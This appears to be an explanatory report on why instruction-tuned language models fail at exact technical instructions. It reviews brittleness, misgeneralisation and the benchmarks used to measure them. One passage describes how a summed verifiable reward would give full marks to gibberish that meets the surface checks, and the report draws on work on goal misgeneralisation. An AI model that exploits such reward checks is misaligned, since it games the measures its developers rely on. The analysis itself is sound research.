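# Brittleness and instruction misgeneralisation in language models given technical instructions

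## Instruction tuning and the ways an instruction can change

A large language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow the text it is given. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model answer questions and carry out requests instead of merely continuing them. Nearly every chatbot and coding assistant depends on it. People now give these systems tasks with exact requirements (convert the readings with this formula, stay under 200 words), and much of the time the systems comply. Yet a small change to a requirement's wording or content can make a model fail at something it did correctly a moment earlier, and the wrong answer is often worded as confidently as the right one was.

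### From base model to tuned model

A base model has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may extend the list with "What is the capital of Germany?", while a tuned model replies that it is Paris.

Tuning usually starts with supervised examples that pair an instruction with a good response. The model still learns by predicting text, but developers mask the instruction out of the training loss so that the model learns to produce responses rather than instructions. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples in 2022, while Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used roughly a million, most of which came from other models.

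Preference training generally follows instruction tuning. People, or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic method, developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons, which gives any response a single score, and then use reinforcement learning to shift the assistant towards high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences. The comparisons don't guarantee that the preferred response obeyed an exact rule.

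Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of a judge to score responses. For example, if the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the program extracts the number from the response and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For computer code it runs tests, and for an instruction about length it can count the words. The model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This process repeats, often many times on the same questions. The model learns nothing at this stage from questions it always or never solves, because every sampled answer earns the same reward. This stage also trains the model only on requirements that somebody has written a check for.

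Heavy use of such rewards produced reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first successful ones. By 2026, several developers had moved to training specialist models separately and then distilling them into one. Kimi K3, for example, was distilled from nine specialists.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of models along with the training data and intermediate versions. From a single base model, they made a Think version, which reasons at length, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. They trained both using supervised examples, preference training and verifiable rewards. They also trained variants with verifiable rewards directly from the base model, skipping the other two stages. Researchers can use releases like this to look for the training stage at which a behaviour first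 appears.

### Technical instructions, and two ways to edit one

In this report, an instruction is technical if it specifies a rule, format, quantity or procedure and someone can check whether the response followed it. For example, "Write at most 600 words" is a technical instruction, regardless of how good the writing is, but "Write a friendly letter" is not.

In an invented example, the manual for a measuring device defines its own temperature scale as F = 2C + 30, where C is the temperature in degrees Celsius. A user pastes the page into a prompt and asks for the device value at 40 degrees Celsius. The correct answer is 2 × 40 + 30 = 110, but the familiar Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, F = 1.8C + 32, gives 104. The model's training data will have included the Fahrenheit formula many times but never this manual, so the model has an expectation, or prior, that favours the wrong answer.

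A manufacturer might reword its manual's rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit as "double the Celsius figure and add 30". The right answer for 40°C under that rule remains 110. Changing the 30 to 32 alters only one character, but it is a rule-changing edit, and the right answer becomes 112. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapted ideas from software testing to language models, separates invariance tests, where the output should stay the same after an edit, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a particular way. Both are necessary, because a model that gives the exact conversion, 104, for every version of the manual would pass the invariance tests while ignoring the manual's rule.

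In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied both sorts of edit to IFEval, a standard benchmark of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. Some variants rephrase the prompt without changing the check. Others change both the constraint and the check, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If a constraint has nothing to adjust, the variant applies it to a new task instead. A further group adds a harmless extra requirement. Each case contains the original prompt and nine variants, and a model gets credit only if it passes all ten.

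OpenAI's GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, passed 95.9% of the original prompts, 90.4% of the sets containing the original and three rephrasings, and 78.4% of the sets of ten. If every prompt carried an independent 4.1% risk of failure, a model would pass all ten only about 66% of the time, so GPT-5's failures must cluster in the same cases.

In a pilot experiment from the same work, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any response that satisfies the lower limit also satisfies the higher one, so the change made the task easier, if anything.

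### Three kinds of failure

On the device manual, a model can go wrong in at least three ways.

Brittleness is a fall in success after a change that should not have made the task harder. For example, the model correctly answers 110 when the manual gives the rule as a formula, but gives a different answer when the same rule is written in words. Misgeneralisation is applying the wrong rule with correct arithmetic, as in the answer 104. Inability is choosing the right rule but failing to carry it out, as in 2 × 40 + 30 = 100.

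| Version of the task | Right answer | Answer from the Fahrenheit formula |
|---|---|---|
| F = 2C + 30, at 40 degrees | 110 | 104 |
| Same rule in other words, at 40 degrees | 110 | 104 |
| 30 changed to 32, at 40 degrees | 112 | 104 |
| F = 2C + 30, at 10 degrees | 50 | 50 |

The idea of misgeneralisation comes from work on agents that learn by reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that could still find its way through the levels of a game in new conditions but no longer pursued the coin it was supposed to collect. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond such agents and added the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they take to mean that a little prompting or further training would bring the capability out. An easy, rough version of this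 test for the device scale is to give the model the bare sum 2 × 40 + 30. If it answers 110, arithmetic was not the obstacle. Applied to instructions, "misgeneralisation" describes which rule the output fits. As in their definition, it does not require the model to have an inner goal or desire.

The categories overlap. A model that answers 110 to the formula and 104 to the version in words is both brittle and misgeneralising, since brittleness is a pattern across several prompts and misgeneralisation can show in a single one. Some answers are also ambiguous, such as a reply of 112 to the original manual, which may be a slip or may combine the device's doubling with the 32 from the Fahrenheit formula. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises the same difficulty about AI systems in general, where pursuit of the wrong goal is often hard to tell from a loss of capability,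 partly because one may cause the other.

Trying to tell them apart is still worthwhile because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that measures which usually improve generalisation may do nothing, or do harm, when a system is competently pursuing the wrong thing. For example, better arithmetic would correct the model that answers 100 but make the model that answers 104 more consistently wrong.

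### Distribution shift, and what one accuracy figure hides

All three failures become more likely under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Shah and colleagues explain that two functions can both do well on the training data but disagree elsewhere, and that which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance. In the device example, the two formulas agree only at 10 degrees, where both give 50. More realistically, suppose that every training example that stated a conversion formula stated the Fahrenheit one. A model could then answer all of these examples correctly by either reading the formula or remembering it, and nothing in training would favour reading it.

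Their language-model example works the same way. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten sample dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. In every sample exactly two values were unknown and the computer asked for both before answering, so all ten also fitted the rule "ask something, then compute". When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher tended to ask a needless question first, such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known.

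An instruction can differ from those in training only in its wording. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had graduate students write new instructions for familiar tasks and compared them with phrasings from the models' training. Averaged over the benchmarks, five models scored between 2.2 and 5.6 percentage points lower with the new instructions. Those models are now outdated, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. The GPT-5 result on rephrasings suggests that the weakness has since shrunk in the best models but has not disappeared.

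A change in the kind of constraint may matter more. The 32-billion-parameter Think model of Ettinger and colleagues scored 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 86.5 and 37.3. These gaps could arise because IFBench's constraints are less familiar to the models or because they are harder, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

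Models with the same accuracy can fail for different reasons. For example, three models could each answer 70 of 100 questions about the device scale correctly. One fails whenever the manual states the rule in words, another sometimes falls back on Fahrenheit, and the third always uses the right rule but makes multiplication errors. If most of the questions concerned temperatures near 10 degrees and allowed some rounding, the Fahrenheit habit would cause few wrong answers.

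To separate ignoring an instruction from inability, testers need at least two measurements on the same item. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models each question twice, once with the usual instruction and once with a conflicting one: choose a wrong option, name the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. Counting how often a model gives the ordinary answer under the conflicting instruction is not enough. A model that cannot do the sums will seldom give the ordinary answer and so will look obedient. (The smallest model in the study, with 0.8 billion parameters, got only 8.7% of one set of arithmetic problems right under the usual instruction.) They therefore restricted the count to questions that the model had answered correctly under the usual instruction:

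failure rate = (questions with the ordinary answer under both instructions) ÷ (questions with the ordinary answer under the usual instruction)

On a reading-comprehension test, the smallest model had a failure rate of about 96%. It kept giving the correct answer when instructed to choose a wrong option. In arithmetic, the measure misses some errors because it counts only replies that revert to the original answer. If the original answer is 20 and the instruction requires 40, a reply of 37 does not count as a failure. A low failure rate therefore shows that a model stopped giving the original answer, but not that it followed the instruction.

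### Three explanations

One explanation is that training habits override the instruction. On this view, the model could apply F = 2C + 30, but it gives the standard answer of 104 because it saw so many ordinary Fahrenheit conversions in training. Another explanation is that training covered too few kinds of instruction, so the model learned to satisfy particular constraints in particular phrasings and has little general skill to apply when a manual contains a new one. Sceptics of both explanations think the tests overstate the problem because ambiguous items, faulty checks and strict scoring turn acceptable responses into failures. Some evidence supports them. Dong and colleagues found flawed or ambiguous prompts in the original IFEval and had to correct them before using it.

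These views differ most clearly in what they predict for rules that contradict what a model knows. If habit is to blame, errors should be most common there and should resemble the answer 104 rather than random slips. If coverage is to blame, models should struggle in unfamiliar technical domains even where no well-known rival formula exists. If the tests are to blame, correcting the test items should remove many of the errors. The implications for larger models and longer reasoning are less clear, since more training could strengthen a habit, while longer reasoning gives the model room to apply the stated rule. Which view is right also affects whether success at following instructions on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and whether a model's calibration (the match between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right) holds up when an instruction is altered.

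## The view that training habits override instructions

One argument for this view is that training scores a response without regard to how the model arrived at it, so a model can score as well by habit as by reading the instruction. If every coding request in the training data asks for comments, a model that always adds them gets full credit, and the habit shows only when a user asks for code without comments.

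### Two rules that fit the same training data

Training can put only weak pressure on a model to follow instructions rather than habit. Suppose a response scores 1 if it obeys the instruction and 0 otherwise, and a share q of training prompts call for something other than the usual response. A model that always follows the instruction averages 1, while a model that always gives the usual response averages 1 − q. The two averages are equal if no prompt calls for an unusual response, and if one in a thousand does, the second model still averages 0.999.

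A tie between rules doesn't determine which one the model will learn. The customary response has an advantage because the base model already found it likely. But supervised training applies a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the demonstrated response, and this loss grows very large when the model gave nearly all the probability to a different response. A few examples that depart from the customary response can therefore have a large effect on the model, even when it strongly favoured that response.

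Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested which rule models learn. They trained an open Qwen model and an open Llama model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The prompt listed the names of the four moves, which were always up, down, left and right during training. At test time the prompt gave new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down, but the puzzles were no harder. The Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones.

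They then kept a renamed prompt but scored the answers by the old names, and the success rate recovered to 93%. The model was still solving the puzzles, but it was writing its moves with the names from its training. This is instruction misgeneralisation as defined in the previous section. Training also seems to have caused it, since early on the models mostly wrote moves that the new prompt allowed, then rapidly stopped.

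A second task gave mixed results. The model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king were each worth 10 in training but 5 in one of the tests. In that test, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 71% to zero, but 68% of its answers were correct under the old values. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 61% to 23%, but only 1% of its answers were correct under the old values, so habit explains very little of its drop.

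Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the part of the prompt that had stayed fixed. When each Sokoban example used four random words as the names of the moves, the Qwen model scored between 84% and 92% on the unseen names, though its score on the original names fell by seven points. This result also fits the view that narrow coverage is to blame, since the training had become more varied. The timing favours the habit view, because the models could use new names before the training and lost the ability during it. The study tested only two tasks and two base models, and a chatbot's training data is never as uniform as the data used here.

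They were answering *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on a version of the same card game with face cards worth 10, then tested it with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Supervised training lowered success under the unseen rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Supervised training lowered the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

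This counts against the simplest form of the habit view. The reinforcement-learning runs also used a single rule, so using the rule and ignoring it earned the same reward there too, but the models kept using it. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already produces, so it tends to change the model less. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a mathematical argument about a much simplified model, in which reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar prompts and supervised training carries over only to methods that its examples cover well. Equal reward for using and ignoring the rule explains how a habit can displace an instruction, but whether that happens depends on the data and the training method.

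### Sentence structure as a stand-in for subject matter

A model's trained habits can depend on the grammar of a request rather than its topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Where is Paris located?", which a model correctly answers with "France". A model trained for the study gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but is meaningless.

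To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure. For example, statements about countries always had one sequence of parts of speech and statements about genres another. The wording was neutral, such as "X is associated with Y", so only the sentence structure indicated what kind of answer was expected. They trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 such examples and then changed the prompts in several ways.

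The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts when the prompt had its usual structure and wording. It completed 93% when synonyms replaced the key words, and did equally well when antonyms reversed the meaning. When the prompt had the structure used for another kind of fact, accuracy dropped to 40%, even though the prompt still expressed the same neutral association. The models with one and seven billion parameters dropped to 42% and 51%, so greater size did not prevent the drop in this range.

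Two other results limit the claim. Given nonsense strings like the one about Paris, the tuned models completed only 13% to 24% of the facts. The 13-billion-parameter model also got 84% right when a paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the structure, so it relied heavily but not entirely on structure. And because the experimenters put the correlation into the data, the experiment shows that models can learn such a shortcut, but not how often ordinary training teaches one.

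Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same shortcut in finished models, using instructions from FlanV2, a public collection that pairs each task with a fixed set of templates. On classifying tweets as positive or negative, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 85% with reworded templates that counted as familiar and 48% with those that counted as foreign. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 69% and 36%. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

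The way they sorted the templates is a further problem. A template counted as familiar for a given item if the model had answered that item correctly with the template's original wording, and as foreign otherwise. Any model that is sensitive to phrasing, for whatever reason, will then do better on rewordings of the familiar templates, so some of the gap would appear even without a link between grammar and subject. The controlled experiment doesn't have this flaw and is the better evidence.

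### Asking for the opposite of what annotators ask for

Another way to look for habits in a finished model is to give it instructions that reverse the conventions of its training data. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Inverse IFEval*. They knew from working with annotation teams that annotators write model responses to a house style, with correct facts, tidy formatting and well-commented code. They listed such conventions and reversed them to get eight types of instruction.

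Some types require the model to depart from its usual style, for example by writing code without comments, advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or a sentence with a set number of typing errors. Others require it to get a stated number of easy questions wrong, to answer from a passage that contains a falsehood, or to obey only the last of several requests that cancel one another. The remaining two types are misleading questions. One is a multiple-choice question with no correct option, and the model should point this out. The other is a puzzle that looks like a classic but has a simpler question. In one example, two people run the length of a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the question is only how far each ran.

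Experts wrote seed questions for each type, and only those that every reviewer accepted were kept. Language models then generated more questions from these seeds across 23 subject areas. Software removed near-duplicates and items of unsuitable length, and experts reviewed the rest. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Another language model judges the responses, and at first it agreed with human scorers on 88% of them. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 98% by choosing the best judge model and prompt layout for each type. The 98% may overstate the agreement if they measured it on the same responses they used to make the choice.

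OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, came first on the English questions with 75.66, and GPT-5 at the same setting scored 73.72. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a large open model that answers without long reasoning, scored 40.28 and came fifteenth, although it had ranked fifth on the ordinary IFEval. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the comparison, so the scores reflect the models of September 2025.

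| Model | Overall (English) | Code without comments, as labelled | Unusual formatting, as labelled | Deliberate wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.66 | 82.93 | 68.35 | 78.85 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.72 | 83.74 | 72.73 | 75.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.59 | 84.96 | 71.72 | 32.62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.33 | 82.93 | 44.78 | 30.82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 40.28 | 85.37 | 21.72 | 21.86 |

Code without comments is the type closest to a technical instruction. Every model in the table did well on it, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct beat o3. These results seem to count against the habit view, but programmers do sometimes ask for code without comments, so the models' training data may have included such requests.

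But the published figures are inconsistent on this point. Zhang and colleagues report 198 code questions and 82 formatting questions across the two languages, which makes 99 and 41 in English. Weighting the eight English scores by those counts gives overall scores of 77.3 for o3 and 47.6 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, but the published totals are 75.66 and 40.28. Swapping the two counts reproduces both totals, so either the counts or the score columns are mislabelled. If the columns are mislabelled, the scores for code without comments are 68.35 for o3, 72.73 for GPT-5 and 21.72 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, and the technical type becomes strong evidence for the habit view. This reading is more likely, because the reported share of computer-science questions, about a fifth of the set, fits 198 code questions better than 82. Until someone checks the labels against the data, the code scores are weak evidence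 for or against the habit view.

Zhang and colleagues drew up to 32 responses per question and kept the best, and four of five models then scored close to 90 or above. The researchers conclude that the models are able to follow the benchmark's instructions. The habit view depends on this conclusion, but keeping the best of many responses can overstate ability. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of failed responses, independently each time, it would pass at least one of 32 failures nearly half the time.

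Some of the test's instructions are contrived. Few people need a paragraph about the Grand Canal with the letter b added to every word, which is one of its examples. Zhang and colleagues accept this and don't claim that the instructions are useful in practice. They compare the test to an IQ test, which measures something general with puzzles that nobody meets in daily life. Their items are meant to show whether a model can follow instructions unlike those it trained on, and they add that users will always have unusual needs that training didn't cover.

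The reply deals with usefulness well enough, but it is weaker for the types of instruction where the "wrong" response may be what the developer wanted. A company that trains its model to be truthful has some reason to accept a low score on instructions to answer wrongly, and that score would then reflect the company's priorities rather than a failure to generalise. GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.62 on that type and above 60 on every other. The comparison with IQ tests also assumes that a high score predicts success on the odd requests that real users make, which the paper doesn't test.

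Some of the published errors fit a different explanation. When asked for exactly three typing errors in a sentence, Claude 4 Opus made four, so it followed the instruction to misspell but miscounted. In the multiple-choice questions with no correct option, the model doesn't disobey any instruction in the prompt. Claude 4 Opus worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, found that 75 was not among the options, and picked 45. That is a bad answer and probably a habit from multiple-choice training, but the user appeared to be asking for one of the listed options. Half of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues singled out for comparison scored below 30 on this type of question.

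Later tests try to measure a model's habits rather than guess at them. *ReFormBench* (2026) first collects each model's unconstrained answer to a question, then uses it to choose which formatting to tell the model to change. It also describes Harness-IF, a 2026 test of coding agents, which observes what an agent does without the target rules and then measures compliance with rules that oppose those defaults. Both tests identify the defaults of the particular model under test, whereas *Inverse IFEval* assumes that all models share one set of conventions. PLSemanticsBench offers a stricter test for technical work by changing the meaning of programming language rules instead of the style of the answer.

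### Patterns set earlier in the conversation

The habit that overrides an instruction can also come from pretraining, because a tuned model keeps the base model's tendency to continue patterns. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) set this tendency against an explicit instruction. For example, a user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". They then insert between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant answers "EU", and ask a new question to see which answer the model gives.

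They tested 16 instructions this way, 13 on all 13 models and three on a smaller group. Five required a fixed phrase, like the one above. Eight required a substantive task, such as translating into Russian after a run of French translations, or answering in JavaScript after a run of Python answers.

Averaged over all conversation lengths, compliance with the fixed-phrase instructions ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The range was narrower for instructions that required real work, from 4% to 70%. Compliance often fell early, and after three contrary exchanges only six of the 13 models still followed a fixed-phrase instruction more than half the time. Longer conversations also push the instruction further back in the prompt, but three short exchanges hardly add enough distance to explain the drop.

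Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, did not predict which models would keep following instructions in the fixed-phrase tasks. The form of the output mattered more. When told to label each question "science" or "humanities" in one word, GPT-5.2 complied only 17% of the time, even though the task required it to read the question. When told to ignore the question and write a few sentences on a set topic, it complied 79% or 94% of the time, depending on the topic. Repeated short outputs seem to be the easiest to copy. Many technical tasks require such outputs, such as a label for each record in a file, so the weakness may matter more there than in ordinary conversation.

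Following the pattern may be reasonable, because the user has apparently put up with a long run of "EU" answers and a sensible assistant might conclude that the instruction was a mistake. In one case, the written reasoning of Hermes-4 70B reached this conclusion about the French translations. In another, its reasoning concluded that the answer should be "USA", but it then answered "EU", which a guess about the user's wishes can't explain. Camassa and Shiller also ran a version in which the prompt disclosed that the earlier answers were planted. Compliance rose in five of the six models they tried, for instance from 14% to 54% in Gemma-3 12B, so some of the original failures were probably reasonable guesses about what the user wanted. Compliance fell from 100% to 52% in Llama 3.3 70B, but with only 15 trials for each length of conversation.

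Here instruction tuning mostly appears to help models follow instructions. Camassa and Shiller compared three training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. On the tasks that asked for real work, average compliance rose from 4% after supervised training to 22% after preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added nothing. "Training habits" therefore covers both the base model's tendency to continue a pattern and the tuned model's learned preferences, which can work against each other.

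Those preferences showed in which instructions the models followed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to say a fixed phrase that was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, and the planted answers stated the opposite, it complied 87% of the time. When the two were swapped, so that it was told to say that the earth is flat or that it hated being helpful, it complied 6% of the time, which Anthropic may find acceptable. Llama 3.3 70B showed a gap of one percentage point because it followed nearly all of the instructions regardless of their content.

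## The view that training covered too few kinds of instruction

Lin and colleagues got their Sokoban models to use new move names by varying the names in the training examples. Defenders of the coverage view expect the same remedy to work in general. They think a model trained on only a few dozen kinds of requirement learns only those, and fails on other kinds even when no old habit competes with the instruction. For example, no well-known rule competes with an instruction that forbids two neighbouring words from starting with the same letter.

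Some older models were trained on so few phrasings that harmless extra words lowered their scores. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added phrases like "without generating unrelated text" to the instructions given to three models. The models had been tuned on FLAN, the template collection whose second version Shaib and colleagues used. They then replaced "text" with nouns common in the templates. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the 20-billion-parameter model's score fell from 53.1% to an average of 33.3%. With the noun "questions" it fell to 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Developers have since moved to much more varied data, and the current dispute is mostly about kinds of constraint.

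### From a checking program to a reward

Most of the evidence concerns constraints that a few lines of code can check. For "use at most 80 words", a program splits the response at its spaces, counts the pieces, and returns 1 if there are 80 or fewer and 0 otherwise. IFEval has 25 such constraint templates, on features such as length, keywords, letter case and layout, and each prompt includes one to three of them.

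The same programs can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, scored each response by adding up its results:

reward = sum over all constraints of (check result × multiplier × weight)

Suppose a prompt asks how to recalibrate the measuring device, in 50 to 80 words, with the word "offset" exactly three times and no commas. A response has 72 words, uses "offset" twice and has no commas, so its check results are 1, 0 and 1. If every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is 2 out of a possible 3. If the trainers double the weight on length, the reward is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 out of 4.

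Pyatkin and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used a method that makes responses scoring above the group's average more likely. Training can therefore reinforce a response that still breaks one of the rules. The summed score also doesn't depend on what the response says about the device, so sixty words of gibberish would earn the maximum score if they included "offset" three times and had no commas.

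### IFEval's 25 templates and IFBench's 58 constraints

By 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's templates, so they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or ending every sentence with an emoji. They collected some constraints from users and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. Most of the prompts add one or two constraints to a real user's request to a chatbot, and annotators checked that the constraints were compatible with the request.

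Models from 2025 did far worse on the new constraints. According to *STAIF* (2026), GPT-4.1 met every constraint in 87.8% of IFEval prompts but only 38.7% of IFBench prompts. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 86.4% and 39.7%.

Pyatkin and colleagues interpret such gaps as overfitting, but the difficulty of the constraints may explain part of them. They deliberately included challenging constraints, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, which would be hard for most models however they were trained. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting because they keep the test the same and change the model's training.

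### What more varied training achieved

For these experiments they wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. Most runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. They report that Tülu 3 8B, an open model, rose from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, although their tables give 44.6 for the last figure. The tables also show that training started from an earlier version of Tülu 3, which had scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench.

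The trained model scored 11 points higher than that version on IFEval and 19 points higher on IFBench. This supports the coverage view, since practice with other constraints helped with ones that the researchers had held back. However, training removed 59% of the failures on IFEval but only 26% of those on IFBench, and the trained model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts.

Some of the test constraints also matched or closely resembled training constraints. The published lists of training and test constraints both include placing a keyword at a given word position in a given sentence. One training constraint forbids repeating any word, and a similar test constraint limits how many times any word may appear. Another training constraint requires one palindrome, and the test version requires ten. All three examples belong to IFBench's word-level category, which had the largest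 rise, from 7.0% to 48.1%.

Pyatkin and colleagues also found that training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though no test prompt has more than three. Practice at combining constraints may teach the model something general. A prompt with six checks also gives the model more feedback than a prompt with three.

Another experiment varied the numbers that filled the blanks in the templates. For example, the model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range, while training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well or better. The model seems to have learned something about particular numbers rather than just the meaning of "at most". But most ordinary answers are shorter than 30 sentences,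 so training on high limits also gave the model little practice at being brief.

IFEval scores fell most when training left out the length or keyword constraints, and barely moved when it left out those on letter case or layout. The starting model already passed 82.9% of the case constraints and 94.2% of the layout constraints, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length, so it had less to learn about case and layout. The small effect of leaving them out therefore may not show transfer to untrained categories.

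The result that fits the coverage view least well comes from training on the 29 new constraints plus a growing number of IFEval's templates, from five up to 25. Scores on IFEval rose as templates were added, but scores on IFBench changed much less. If variety alone built a general skill, twenty more kinds of constraint should have noticeably improved performance on IFBench's unfamiliar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues still conclude that a larger and more varied set improves generalisation, so the disagreement is over how much it helps.

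Research on supervised tuning data gives the view some further support. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on selected, higher-quality subsets improved scores on knowledge tests but not on IFEval, where training on the full dataset worked best. It concludes that following instructions depends more on coverage than on quality. But the full dataset was also larger, so the result doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

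### Transfer to kinds of constraint absent from training

A short program can't check many requirements, such as "write in a formal style". *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) included them by using two checkers. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks everything else. Each checker returns 1 if the response meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two. A response with the right length but the wrong style therefore gets 0.5.

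After training on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, the IFEval score of a version of Tülu 3 that had received only supervised training rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. The training data contained five kinds of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style), but scores rose on most of IFEval's other kinds too. The exceptions were constraints on how a response starts or ends, and constraints on its language, where the model already scored 100%. The gains were larger for the kinds that training had covered.

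The model also improved on longer conversations in several languages, although all the training data consisted of single exchanges in English. Its score on the third turn of Multi-IF, which tests such conversations, rose from 40.3% to 54.0%. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the category experiment on Tülu 3, but IFEval's constraints are relatively easy, and Peng and colleagues did not test the model on the 58 harder ones.

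The judging model mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded only the code checks, the trained model reached 74.7% on IFEval, but its score on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints, fell from 63% before training to 59%.

Transfer can be much weaker when the tasks differ more. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on two datasets, IFTrain and LIFT-Train. The LIFT-Train tasks involve writing whole documents, with constraints on individual sections, including what each section must discuss. Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16.0 points and the score on their own document test by 2.8. Training on LIFT-Train raised the document test score by 39.9 points and the IFBench score by only 0.8.

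That is consistent with the claim that models learn what their training covers. It also counts against the idea that enough variety of any sort will produce a general skill, because LIFT-Train is varied and still barely improved performance on IFBench's constraints.

Goldstein and colleagues found more transfer between similar tasks. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on prompts with constraints on individual sections, prompts with constraints on the whole response, or both kinds. Training only on section prompts produced about 69% of the gain on whole-response prompts that training on both kinds produced. Training only on whole-response prompts produced about 47% of the corresponding gain on section prompts.

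### IFBench scores in 2026

The best models have improved a great deal since IFBench came out. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an undated leaderboard from a company that tests models, ranks xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. In May 2026 Ai2, the institute that created IFBench, published Artificial Analysis' scores for more models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 77.1% and GPT-5.5 had 75.9%, while three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

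The gap between models' scores on IFEval and IFBench has narrowed but not closed. LLM Stats, a website that collects scores, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench, a difference of 18.5 points, compared with 49 for GPT-4.1. These figures need confirming, because the site's *IFBench* page also ranks Hermes 3 70B, a model from 2024, above every other model.

General ability doesn't explain the differences between developers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 57 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but they were at least 18 points apart on IFBench. Ai2 quotes an Artificial Analysis employee who says that models rarely get better at following complex instructions as a by-product of training for coding or tool use, which is what the coverage view predicts.

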